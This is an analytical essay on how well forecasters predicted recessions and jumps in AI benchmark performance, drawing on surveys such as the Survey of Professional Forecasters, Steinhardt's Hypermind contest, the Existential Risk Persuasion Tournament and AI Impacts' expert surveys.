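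All these counts look only at years that turned out to be recessions, so they are open to the forecaster's dilemma, and even an ideal forecaster would look somewhat too optimistic in them. Looking at every year in which forecasters predicted a contraction avoids this problem. In April of the year before, the consensus made 13 such predictions and was right 5 times, about three times the base rate, so its few predictions did carry information. But April forecasts were barely lower than usual before recessions. The average for years that became recessions was very close to the average for all years, so forecasters had almost no idea which countries were in danger. The two averages began to separate around the middle of the year. By October the consensus had cut its forecast in 134 of the 153 cases, but forecasters tend to cut their forecasts in ordinary years too, so this count overstates how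 well they saw recessions coming.

### The odds American forecasters gave

Economists in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters estimate the probability that GDP will fall. *Are We in a Recession?* (Scavette, 2014) compares the panel's average probability for the current quarter with the NBER's recession dates from the end of 1968 to early 2014. The average was 59.8% in the 29 recession quarters and 11.8% in the other 153.

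| Panel's probability of falling GDP this quarter | Quarters | Share in recession |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 131 | 0% |
| 20–30% | 14 | 21% |
| 30–50% | 15 | 60% |
| 50–80% | 13 | 62% |
| Above 80% | 9 | 100% |

Treating any probability above 30% as a warning would have caught 26 of the 29 recession quarters, with false warnings in 11 of the 153 others. The panel's Brier score is about 0.06, calculated from Scavette's groups. Always forecasting the 16% base rate would have scored 0.134, so the panel's skill score is about 0.55, far above that of the analyst in the 100-year example.

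The panel also did better than a standard indicator, an index of employment, income, industrial production and sales published by the Conference Board, a business research group. Scavette fitted a statistical model to the panel's probabilities and to the index, and found that the panel's probabilities identified 66% of recession quarters and the index 38%, even though the index had the advantage of later data revisions. The two were almost equally accurate in quarters without a recession.

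But panelists give these probabilities halfway through the quarter in question, and in most recession quarters the news is already bad because the recession began earlier. In the first quarter of 2008, just after the Great Recession began, the panel's probability was 47.3%. It reached its record of 94.4% a year later.

The Anxious Index, the panel's probability for the following quarter, is a harder test. Rekenthaler, in *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?*, counted ten times by 2024 when it rose above 30% after a calmer period. Eight of these signals matched recessions, and two, in 1988 and 2022, were false alarms. But the signals usually came after the recession had started. In August 1990, a month after the economy peaked in July, the index was only 17.9%, and it did not reach 41.5% until November.

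Forecasters did better with the 2001 recession. The index reached 32% in February of that year, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index*, and the NBER later dated the start of the recession to March. The panel may have been partly lucky, because Loungani and Trehan thought GDP might not have fallen at all that year without the September 11 attacks.

Rekenthaler says he chose the 30% cut-off himself. A 20% cut-off would have given earlier warnings of the recessions that began in 1980 and 2007, but also several more false alarms. He considered using forecasts that looked further ahead, but found that accuracy drops sharply beyond one quarter.

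On average the panel overstates the risk that GDP will fall. Liow calculated in *Waiting nervously for the Anxious Index* that the index had averaged 19%, while GDP fell in only 14% of quarters. Yet BNP Paribas' *US* (2022) points out that the same panel's growth forecasts are mostly too optimistic during recessions, even one quarter ahead. Both can be true if panelists always allow for some risk of a fall but seldom know when to raise their estimate, so they overstate the risk in many quiet quarters and understate it when GDP does fall.

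### The Great Recession, month by month

The NBER dates the Great Recession from December 2007 to June 2009. In *Economic Forecasting in the Great Recession*, Stekler and Talwar (2011) studied it using a monthly *Wall Street Journal* survey of 50 to 60 business economists, who estimated the probability of a recession within 12 months and forecast quarterly growth.

| Survey | Average odds of a recession within 12 months | Economists expecting GDP to fall in the current quarter |
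|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | 33.5% | 0 |
| December 2007 | 38.0% | 3 |
| January 2008 | 42.1% | 4 |
| February 2008 | 48.9% | 12 |
| March 2008 | 64.5% | 28 |
| April 2008 | 70.9% | 30 |
| June 2008 | 60.8% | 15 |
| July 2008 | 63.0% | 5 |
| September 2008 | 60.2% | 3 |
| October 2008 | 89.3% | 46 |
| November 2008 | 96.4% | all but 3 |

Economists on average put the odds of a recession at about 23% in February 2007, and their estimate jumped from 28% to 36% between August and September. They saw the risk growing before the recession began, but on average they didn't think a recession was more likely than not until March 2008, three months after it started.

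Their growth forecasts gave less warning. In November 2007 they expected growth to pick up during 2008, from 1.9% in the first quarter to 2.8% in the last. By March they had cut their forecasts for the first two quarters to 0.1% and 0.4%, but they still expected about 2% in the second half. The average forecast did not show negative growth in any quarter of 2008 until after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September.

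Between April and September, most of the economists who had expected GDP to fall changed their minds. They had reason to, because the government's figures at the time showed growth of 1.0% in the first quarter and 2.8% in the second, which Stekler and Talwar attribute partly to a temporary tax rebate. Later revisions changed those figures to −0.7% and 0.6%, and the third quarter's from −0.5% to −4.0%. Economists who kept their spring forecasts would have been closer to the truth, but the official data would have contradicted them for months.

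The data weren't to blame for the forecast errors that followed. At the start of September 2008, economists' average forecast for fourth-quarter GDP growth was 0.6%. They cut it to −1.2% in October, −3.0% in November and −4.3% in December, when the quarter was almost over. GDP fell at a rate of 6.3% that quarter. In December they also forecast a fall of 2.5% for the first quarter of 2009, but GDP fell by 5.5%.

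Federal Reserve staff revised their forecasts in much the same way. Stekler and Talwar found in the minutes of the Fed's policy meetings that in January 2008 the staff still expected a stronger second half. In March they expected a fall in the first half and slow growth afterward. At the end of October they first forecast a contraction lasting into the middle of 2009.

The odds gave some warning of the recession. They were 38% when it began, well above their level a year earlier. The average growth forecast gave no warning, and neither kind of forecast indicated how deep the recession would be.

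Disagreement among forecasters does not appear to give reliable early warning of recessions. In the *Wall Street Journal* survey, the spread of current-quarter forecasts widened as the recession went on and narrowed near its end, and Stekler and Talwar wondered whether it could serve as an indicator. *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?*, by Loungani, Stekler and Tamirisa, studied forecasts for 78 countries from 1989 to 2008 and found that disagreement rises during recessions but does not reliably rise in the months before them. In advanced economies, disagreement was slightly lower than usual two and three months before a recession.

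### Recoveries

Forecasters predict recoveries much better than recessions. For 26 industrial countries, Loungani and Trehan report that forecasts made at the start of a recovery year missed growth by about 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with almost 2 points at the start of a recession year. In April of the year before a recovery year, the consensus forecast was 2.1% growth, and actual growth averaged 2%. Forecasts made in April of the year before a recession year missed by 3.5 points.

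These figures are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem, because forecasters usually expect next year to be normal, and in rich countries the year after a recession usually is. In January 1990 the consensus forecast for US growth in 1991 was 2.5%, and it stayed above 2% until Iraq invaded Kuwait that August. That forecast was badly wrong, but the consensus forecast for 1992, made during 1991, was also about 2.5% and was nearly right.

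The habit fails when a recession lasts longer than a year. Britain's recession lasted through 1991 and 1992, but throughout 1991 forecasters expected 1992 to be an ordinary year, and didn't recognise their mistake until the middle of 1992. Loungani and Trehan found the same pattern in other long recessions in industrial countries, though there were few such recessions.

Loungani and Trehan cite research showing that US recessions since the Second World War became more likely to end the longer they lasted, while expansions did not. So forecasters have good reason to expect a recovery soon once a recession is under way, but an expansion's age doesn't help them predict when it will end.

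Loungani, Stekler and Tamirisa also found smaller forecast errors for recoveries than for recessions, but they called the record on recoveries imperfect. In emerging economies, fast recoveries were harder to predict than slow ones.

The *Wall Street Journal* panel predicted the timing of the 2009 recovery better than its strength. In October 2008 it expected growth to return in the second quarter of 2009, but by December it had correctly moved the date to the third quarter. That month it forecast third-quarter growth of 1.3%, and the actual figure was 2.2%. It also underestimated fourth-quarter growth, which was 5.6%.

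### The pandemic of 2020

The NBER dates the next US peak to February 2020, just before the COVID-19 shutdowns. The Philadelphia Fed's panelists completed their February questionnaires before the shutdowns began and did not answer another until the spring. By the time their odds passed Rekenthaler's 30% mark, share prices had already rallied. Rekenthaler wrote that investors who followed the panel benefited from its delay.

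A panel of economists could not reasonably be expected to foresee a pandemic, so the 2020 recession is weak evidence of how well they forecast the economy. Governments and firms still needed a warning, but a survey conducted once a quarter could not have given them one, even if its panelists had changed their minds within days.

### The recession that did not come in 2023

Two years later forecasters made the opposite error. GDP fell at annual rates of 1.6% and 0.6% in the first two quarters of 2022, then grew by 2.9% in the third, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Fourth Quarter 2022 Economic Review and Outlook* (2022). The two declines met the popular definition of a recession, but the NBER committee did not date one. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly to bring down inflation, and many economists thought the increases would cause a recession.

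The panel in the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) put the probability of a fall in GDP at 47.2%, 49.4%, 46.1% and 43.5% for the four quarters of 2023. The first figure, known as the Anxious Index, was the highest since 2009, and the last was the highest ever recorded for a quarter that far ahead, according to Yardeni QuickTakes' *The Most Widely Anticipated Recession Ever*. Members of the National Association for Business Economics put the odds of a recession in 2023 above 50%, CFO Dive reported, although they expected employers to keep adding jobs. In December a survey by Bankrate, a personal finance website, put the odds at 64%. Its senior analyst, Mark Hamrick, told The Spokesman-Review that a recession would be the most widely predicted one he could remember.

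GDP grew in every quarter of 2023. A year after its gloomy forecast, the panel estimated growth for the year at 2.4% in the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023). It still gave a 31.8% chance that GDP was falling that quarter, and it raised its estimates of the chance of a decline in the next three quarters.

The four probabilities for 2023 have an average Brier score of 0.217. Someone who had said 14% each time, the long-run share of quarters with falling GDP, would have done better, scoring 0.02. But the four quarters amount to little more than one event, because whatever kept the economy growing in the spring probably helped in the autumn too. A forecaster who puts the chance of a fall in GDP at 47% expects it not to happen about half the time, so one year of growth can't show that the true risk was lower. Even the surveys that put the odds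 of a recession at 64% left about one chance in three that it wouldn't come.

The panel's median growth forecast, however, did not predict a recession. It showed growth of 0.2% in each of the first two quarters of 2023 and 0.7% for the year. Under the IMF paper's rule, which counts only forecasts below zero as recession forecasts, it would be a correct forecast of no recession, even though it was 1.7 points too low. This is one reason false alarms in the 63 countries look so rare. Forecasters who are worried about a recession usually lower their growth forecast toward zero without going below it, so a count of negative forecasts misses much of their excessive pessimism and some of their warnings.

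A few forecasters did predict that GDP would shrink. The 16 participants in the Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey* (2022), a separate twice-yearly poll, expected it to grow at a rate of 0.4% in the first half of 2023 and shrink at a rate of 1.0% in the second.

### The odds since 2025

A smaller scare followed in 2025, when the Trump administration imposed new import taxes. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025), the panel expected third-quarter growth of 1.3% and gave a 22.8% chance that GDP would fall. The economy then grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, the fastest in two years, according to Bankrate's *From AI bubble fears to the job market’s ‘Great Freeze’* (2026). The panel raised its estimate of growth for all of 2025 from 1.4% in the spring to 1.7% in the summer and 1.9% in the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional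 Forecasters* (2025). NABE's forecasters also raised their forecast for 2026 growth, from 1.3% in June to 2% in November, according to CP24's *Economists see slightly faster US growth, sticky inflation in 2026* (2025).

Some economists stayed worried for longer. In a survey reported in Bankrate's *The U.S. economy is slowing* (October 2025), they put the chance of a recession by September 2026 at 39%, up from 35% a quarter earlier, and expected unemployment to reach 4.6% by then. In the summer of 2026, the Philadelphia Fed's panel expected third-quarter unemployment of 4.2% and growth of 2.5%, and it nearly halved its estimate of the risk that GDP would fall that quarter.

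Those figures make a recession by September 2026 look unlikely, but they don't rule one out. The NBER committee took a year to announce the December 2007 peak, and the economists who in the summer of 2008 stopped expecting GDP to fall also had growth figures to support them.

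## Did experts foresee the jumps in AI capability between 2021 and 2025?

The record of AI forecasts is much shorter than that of recession forecasts, and most of it comes from a few contests and surveys. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. He asked for the best score any system would reach by June 30 in each of the next four years. The forecasters answered more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

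### Steinhardt's contest

Two of the benchmarks tested language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. MATH contains contest problems for which the system must produce its own answers. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested vision. Something Something v2 measures whether a system recognises what is happening in a video, and adversarial CIFAR-10 measures whether it can identify pictures subtly altered to fool it.

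The forecasters were 60 to 70 people on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions. They gave a probability distribution for each score. The table shows their point estimates for the first deadline and the scores that AI systems had reached by then.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score reached | Within the forecasters' 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
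| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Well-calibrated forecasters should see one result in ten fall outside their 90% ranges. If the four results were independent, such forecasters would still have two or more misses about one time in 20, so the number of misses alone could be bad luck. The size of the error on MATH is harder to explain that way. The errors also went in both directions, since forecasters expected more progress on adversarial CIFAR-10 than there was.

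The forecasters expected the best MATH score, 6.9% in August 2021, to nearly double in a year, then reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Their optimism surprised Steinhardt, who said he wasn't sure that even the top of his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. Then Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, scored 50.3% three years ahead of the forecast. By 2025 the best models scored above 97% on a 500-problem subset of the benchmark.

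Google published Minerva's result on June 30, 2022, the day of the deadline. If it had published a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. The forecast of 21% for June 2023 would have been far too low either way, because the best score by then was 69.6%. When progress comes in jumps, a forecaster's accuracy at a single deadline can depend heavily on when a company publishes its results.

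Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Prize money came to about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, also missed, even though Steinhardt paid it about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026 and put no limit on the shape of its forecast. The 2022 result was already at around the 75th percentile of that forecast. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had published his own predictions, was even further off on MATH than the Hypermind crowd. He thought a freer interface might have saved his MMLU forecast but almost certainly not the one for MATH.

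Such a jump had happened at least once before. On LAMBADA, an older test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication. Only a few teams had tried MATH by mid-2021, so forecasters had good reason to allow for a very wide range of results.

Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters. He had expected slower progress than they did, and he believed his colleagues expected even slower progress. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because its problems were so far beyond the reach of AI. No researchers had registered predictions he could check, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents his suspicion as a finding that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did.

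### The second round

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. A year later, he compared them with other people's forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in*. By then, the best MATH score was 69.6%, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, achieved by GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in March 2023.

Both scores had risen by about 19 points in a year, and this time some forecasters anticipated the gains. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, the public forecasting platform, gave similar forecasts and did slightly better. Although Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information, the MMLU result was far outside their range, while the MATH result was within it. Steinhardt had warned that their MMLU median, then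 72.5%, was too low, because he estimated that combining two existing methods would reach 74.2%.

Steinhardt had published his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed several possible sources of improvement on MATH, such as larger models and better ways of getting them to reason step by step, and most of them contributed. But he had forgotten that companies would also train larger models on more data. He concluded that his reasoning was good but not great, and noted that he had only two results to go on.

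Minerva probably explains part of the improvement between the rounds. Anyone forecasting in July 2022 had just seen the best MATH score rise by 43 points at once, which made a rise of 19 points easier to imagine. The forecasters who gave the best answers had also followed the research closely enough to list what might cause such a rise.

One participant in Hypermind's contest wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's review that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. People with access to the model therefore already knew about the jump, but their obligations to OpenAI kept that information out of the forecasts.

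### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), was under way at the same time. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the first results, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online, with superforecasters and experts in separate groups. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated and forecast again.

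Participants could win prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and the organisers also rewarded arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The table shows the probabilities participants had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests how well AI systems answer questions about long texts. The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for high-school students. AI systems first performed at gold-medal level on its problems in July 2025.

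| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Institute's summary does not define the probability of an achieved score, and the definition affects how bad these figures look. If it means the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, good forecasters would average about 50% over many questions, and the superforecasters' 20.1% for QuALITY would be unremarkable, since one result in five should surprise a forecaster that much. If it means the chance of a score within some band around the actual one, even an excellent forecaster would give a low figure if the band was narrow. Either way, the summary reports that the scores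 were significantly higher than participants expected, and experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did.

Steinhardt had expected something like this. In his 2023 review he compared the tournament's forecasts for 2024 with the latest ones on Metaculus, which had an extra year of data. Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that the best MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the AI experts'. For MATH the chances were 25% and 15%. He ranked Metaculus and himself above the AI experts, followed by the superforecasters and then Hypermind.

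Before they talked to the experts, the superforecasters gave even lower forecasts on MATH. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had already scored 50.3%. Steinhardt thought they had missed the result, perhaps for lack of time, and that the AI experts may have done better simply because they had heard about it. By the later rounds, at least one participant had read about his first contest and took it as a warning not to underestimate progress.

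*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasting, concludes from Steinhardt's posts that machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. But nobody had measured the researchers' calibration in the first year. Steinhardt said his view of experts changed because he had been comparing casual hallway conversations with formal predictions for money, made by people who had chosen to take part.

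### Equal accuracy overall, and the changes that did not come

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

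Since experts did better on AI, superforecasters must have made up the difference elsewhere. They came closer on two climate technologies, for which the Forecasting Research Institute reports these median forecasts for 2024:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

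Forecasters expected cheap green hydrogen and a rapid increase in carbon capture, and neither happened. The experts' median for carbon capture was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The experts may simply have been more optimistic about whatever they work on, so these results don't show that they were better at predicting which technologies were about to advance quickly.

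Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, the no-change forecast and trend extrapolation. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The Institute attributes these results to many questions being about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

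This comparison covers every subject in the tournament, so it is weak evidence about the AI questions. The no-change forecast would have failed completely on MATH. Whether extrapolation would have done better depends on whether the AI scores were following a fast trend or breaking from a slower one.

### Are four questions enough?

Four questions is a small sample, and better language models can improve results on all of them at once, so there may have been only one or two independent surprises.

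The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how independent the four outcomes were. If they were fully independent, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. If they all had the same cause, the chance of all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. An 8.6% event is not very surprising for people who forecast often. The superforecasters' result is harder to attribute to bad luck, but a single 2.3% event is still weak grounds for judging a whole method.

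The same reasoning applies to the gap between the two groups. If the four questions were independent, multiplying the ratios of the groups' probabilities would give evidence of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI, but only about 3 to 1 if the four were really one event.

Steinhardt's contests add less new evidence because they also used MATH and MMLU. Still, they show that a separate group of forecasters made the same kind of mistake a year earlier, when the best MATH score was 6.9%. However, the 38 resolved questions also included indicators of AI progress other than these four benchmarks, which an average over the four leaves out.

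*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* shows that the tournament's participants also expected slower growth in the inputs to AI progress than Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, did. Epoch's range for annual growth in spending on training a model was 34% to 91%. Superforecasters' range was 6% to 11%, and the experts' was 6% to 20%, although these experts included specialists in other subjects. At 11% a year, spending a little more than doubles in eight years, while at 34% it rises tenfold. Participants expected algorithms to improve more slowly than Epoch did, too. Epoch's figures are estimates, so they can't show who was right, but the gap suggests that the low benchmark forecasts came from a general expectation of slower growth rather than a misunderstanding of particular tests.

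Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 probably underestimated how fast language models would improve at mathematics and exam questions. The evidence that experts forecast AI better than superforecasters do is much weaker.

Nor can these results tell us whom to believe about the more distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and found no significant relationship between accuracy and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Superforecasters put the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists at 1%, and experts put it at 9%. Artificial general intelligence usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. For a broader question about advanced AI, the superforecasters put the 50% point at 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts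 tell us about AI timelines?*

### How AI researchers changed their minds

Machine learning researchers gave almost the same date that summer, though in answer to a differently worded question. The research group AI Impacts has asked researchers four times since 2016 when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence". Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

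| When researchers answered | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the newest edition of the survey, gives the dates in this series. AI Impacts published that edition in September 2026. The report gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, but a later paper on the surveys implies 2060.

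No one can score these dates yet, but how much they moved is a rough measure of how surprised researchers were. From 2016 to 2022 the date came forward by only a year or two, even though GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out in that time. It then came forward by 12 or 13 years in fourteen months. Researchers who had expected language models to improve about as fast as they did would have had no reason to revise their forecasts so much. AI Impacts reports that the expected time to human-level performance fell by between one and five decades, depending on the question, and that individuals disagreed strongly.

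The respondents differed between surveys. AI Impacts invited authors from two major machine learning conferences in 2022 and from six publication venues in 2023, which could explain part of the fall between those years. It probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical and the forecast date came another five years earlier in the December 2024 survey, which also drew on six venues.

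The wording of the question affected the forecasts more than any development in AI did. AI Impacts also asked when it would be feasible to fully automate every occupation. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it should be possible to automate every occupation, so this date should be close to the one for high-level machine intelligence. In the 2022 survey, however, the date for all occupations was 2164, about a century later. It moved to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024, still 56 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. A government that planned around either date would be relying on how the question happened to be worded. But both dates moved earlier after ChatGPT, so that shift is easier to trust than the dates themselves.

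A 50% date also doesn't show how likely researchers thought high-level machine intelligence was to arrive much earlier. In the 2023 survey, they gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

The surveys also asked about narrower abilities, which are easier to check. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that in mid-2022 researchers thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay or answering easily searchable questions better than an expert, and ChatGPT came out months later. The essayist Scott Alexander is kinder to the experts in *Through a Glass Darkly*, where he writes that only the 352 experts surveyed in 2016 predicted the AI revolution. That survey also asked when AI would be able to write such an essay.

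Researchers can deserve credit for expecting such abilities even though they missed how quickly they would come. The 2016 respondents gave dates for abilities that many people would have dismissed. But researchers in 2022, with six more years of evidence, barely changed the date for high-level machine intelligence, and they had little idea that they would change their minds within months.

The newest survey also has weaknesses as a guide to the next jump. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 responses, about 10%, then kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The answers were more than 18 months old when it published them. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to build its list. The survey is therefore likely to miss many of the people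 who hear about a jump before it becomes public, as the forecaster who knew GPT-4's score did.

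## Have forecasts of AI made since the end of 2024 been closer?

The forecasters who underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU answered before ChatGPT came out. Forecasters two years later had seen language models beat predictions repeatedly and had more benchmark scores to extrapolate from. One group came much closer when forecasting test scores a year ahead. Others still underestimated AI test scores, and several groups expected AI to help people in practice far more than it did.

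### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, an online publication, invited people to forecast where AI would stand a year later, and Epoch AI analysed the answers. The 421 respondents came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Of the respondents, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. A few had serious forecasting credentials, but this was mostly a junior, self-selected group that expected AI to advance quickly, so its accuracy is a poor guide to how established experts would have done.

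Respondents forecast the best score on five benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, on which a score of 1 matches human experts. SWE-bench Verified uses real problems from Python software projects, Cybench uses tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath contains extremely hard mathematics problems. Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

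| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

On the four benchmarks scored in per cent, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. A no-change forecast would have missed by 40. The errors also went in both directions, and the ranges were about as wide as they should have been, since 81% of them contained the result on average across the five benchmarks. (Epoch AI later corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, so the share in that row may refer to the older figure.)

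The overall median FrontierMath forecast was probably so close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it. One of Epoch AI's researchers also overestimated progress after o3, expecting in May 2025 that the best score would be clearly above 50% by the end of the year.

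The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Based on the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI thinks many respondents called the test hard without extrapolating its past scores. Many also expected companies to hold back high scores because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. Respondents correctly expected companies to train hard for SWE-bench Verified, but scores still stalled near 81%. In February 2026, OpenAI offered a partial explanation. It had audited problems that models often failed and found that most had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

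People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Their average accuracy score was slightly worse, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The survey also covered risk. OpenAI rates its own models' dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical, and respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, though three related events are too few to show much.

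Respondents were furthest off on revenue. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (roughly the latest month's sales times 12) to be $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of their 80% ranges contained that figure. Part of the error came from the starting figure the AI Digest gave them, $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

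They made the opposite error about public opinion. Before the survey, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was 0.625%. A forecast of no change would have been much closer. Epoch AI suspects that respondents chose round numbers, but some of those with the highest forecasts thought job losses and safety fears would make AI a major public concern within the year.

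### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its 339 experts as the kind of people policymakers would consult. They include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Each month the Institute asks them new questions, which it also puts to superforecasters and members of the public for comparison.

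Most of the panel's questions concern the end of 2026, 2030 or 2040, so few can be scored yet. But AI systems have already exceeded some of the forecasts. In the panel's early surveys, the median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030 on all but the hardest group of problems. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had scored 98% on a corrected version of that hardest group. The best score on the easier problems has therefore almost certainly passed 75%, about four years ahead of the forecast.

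The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey that ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

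That result comes from a test of only 15 hard problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. When the experts answered, the best models had solved one each and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%, but with so few problems that score is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 12% and 62%. The question also counts the highest score any model reaches, and the problems change over time, so each new model or set of problems is another chance for a lucky high score. Both effects make the experts' error look somewhat larger than it was, although they had expected the best model to need five years to get from one problem to five.

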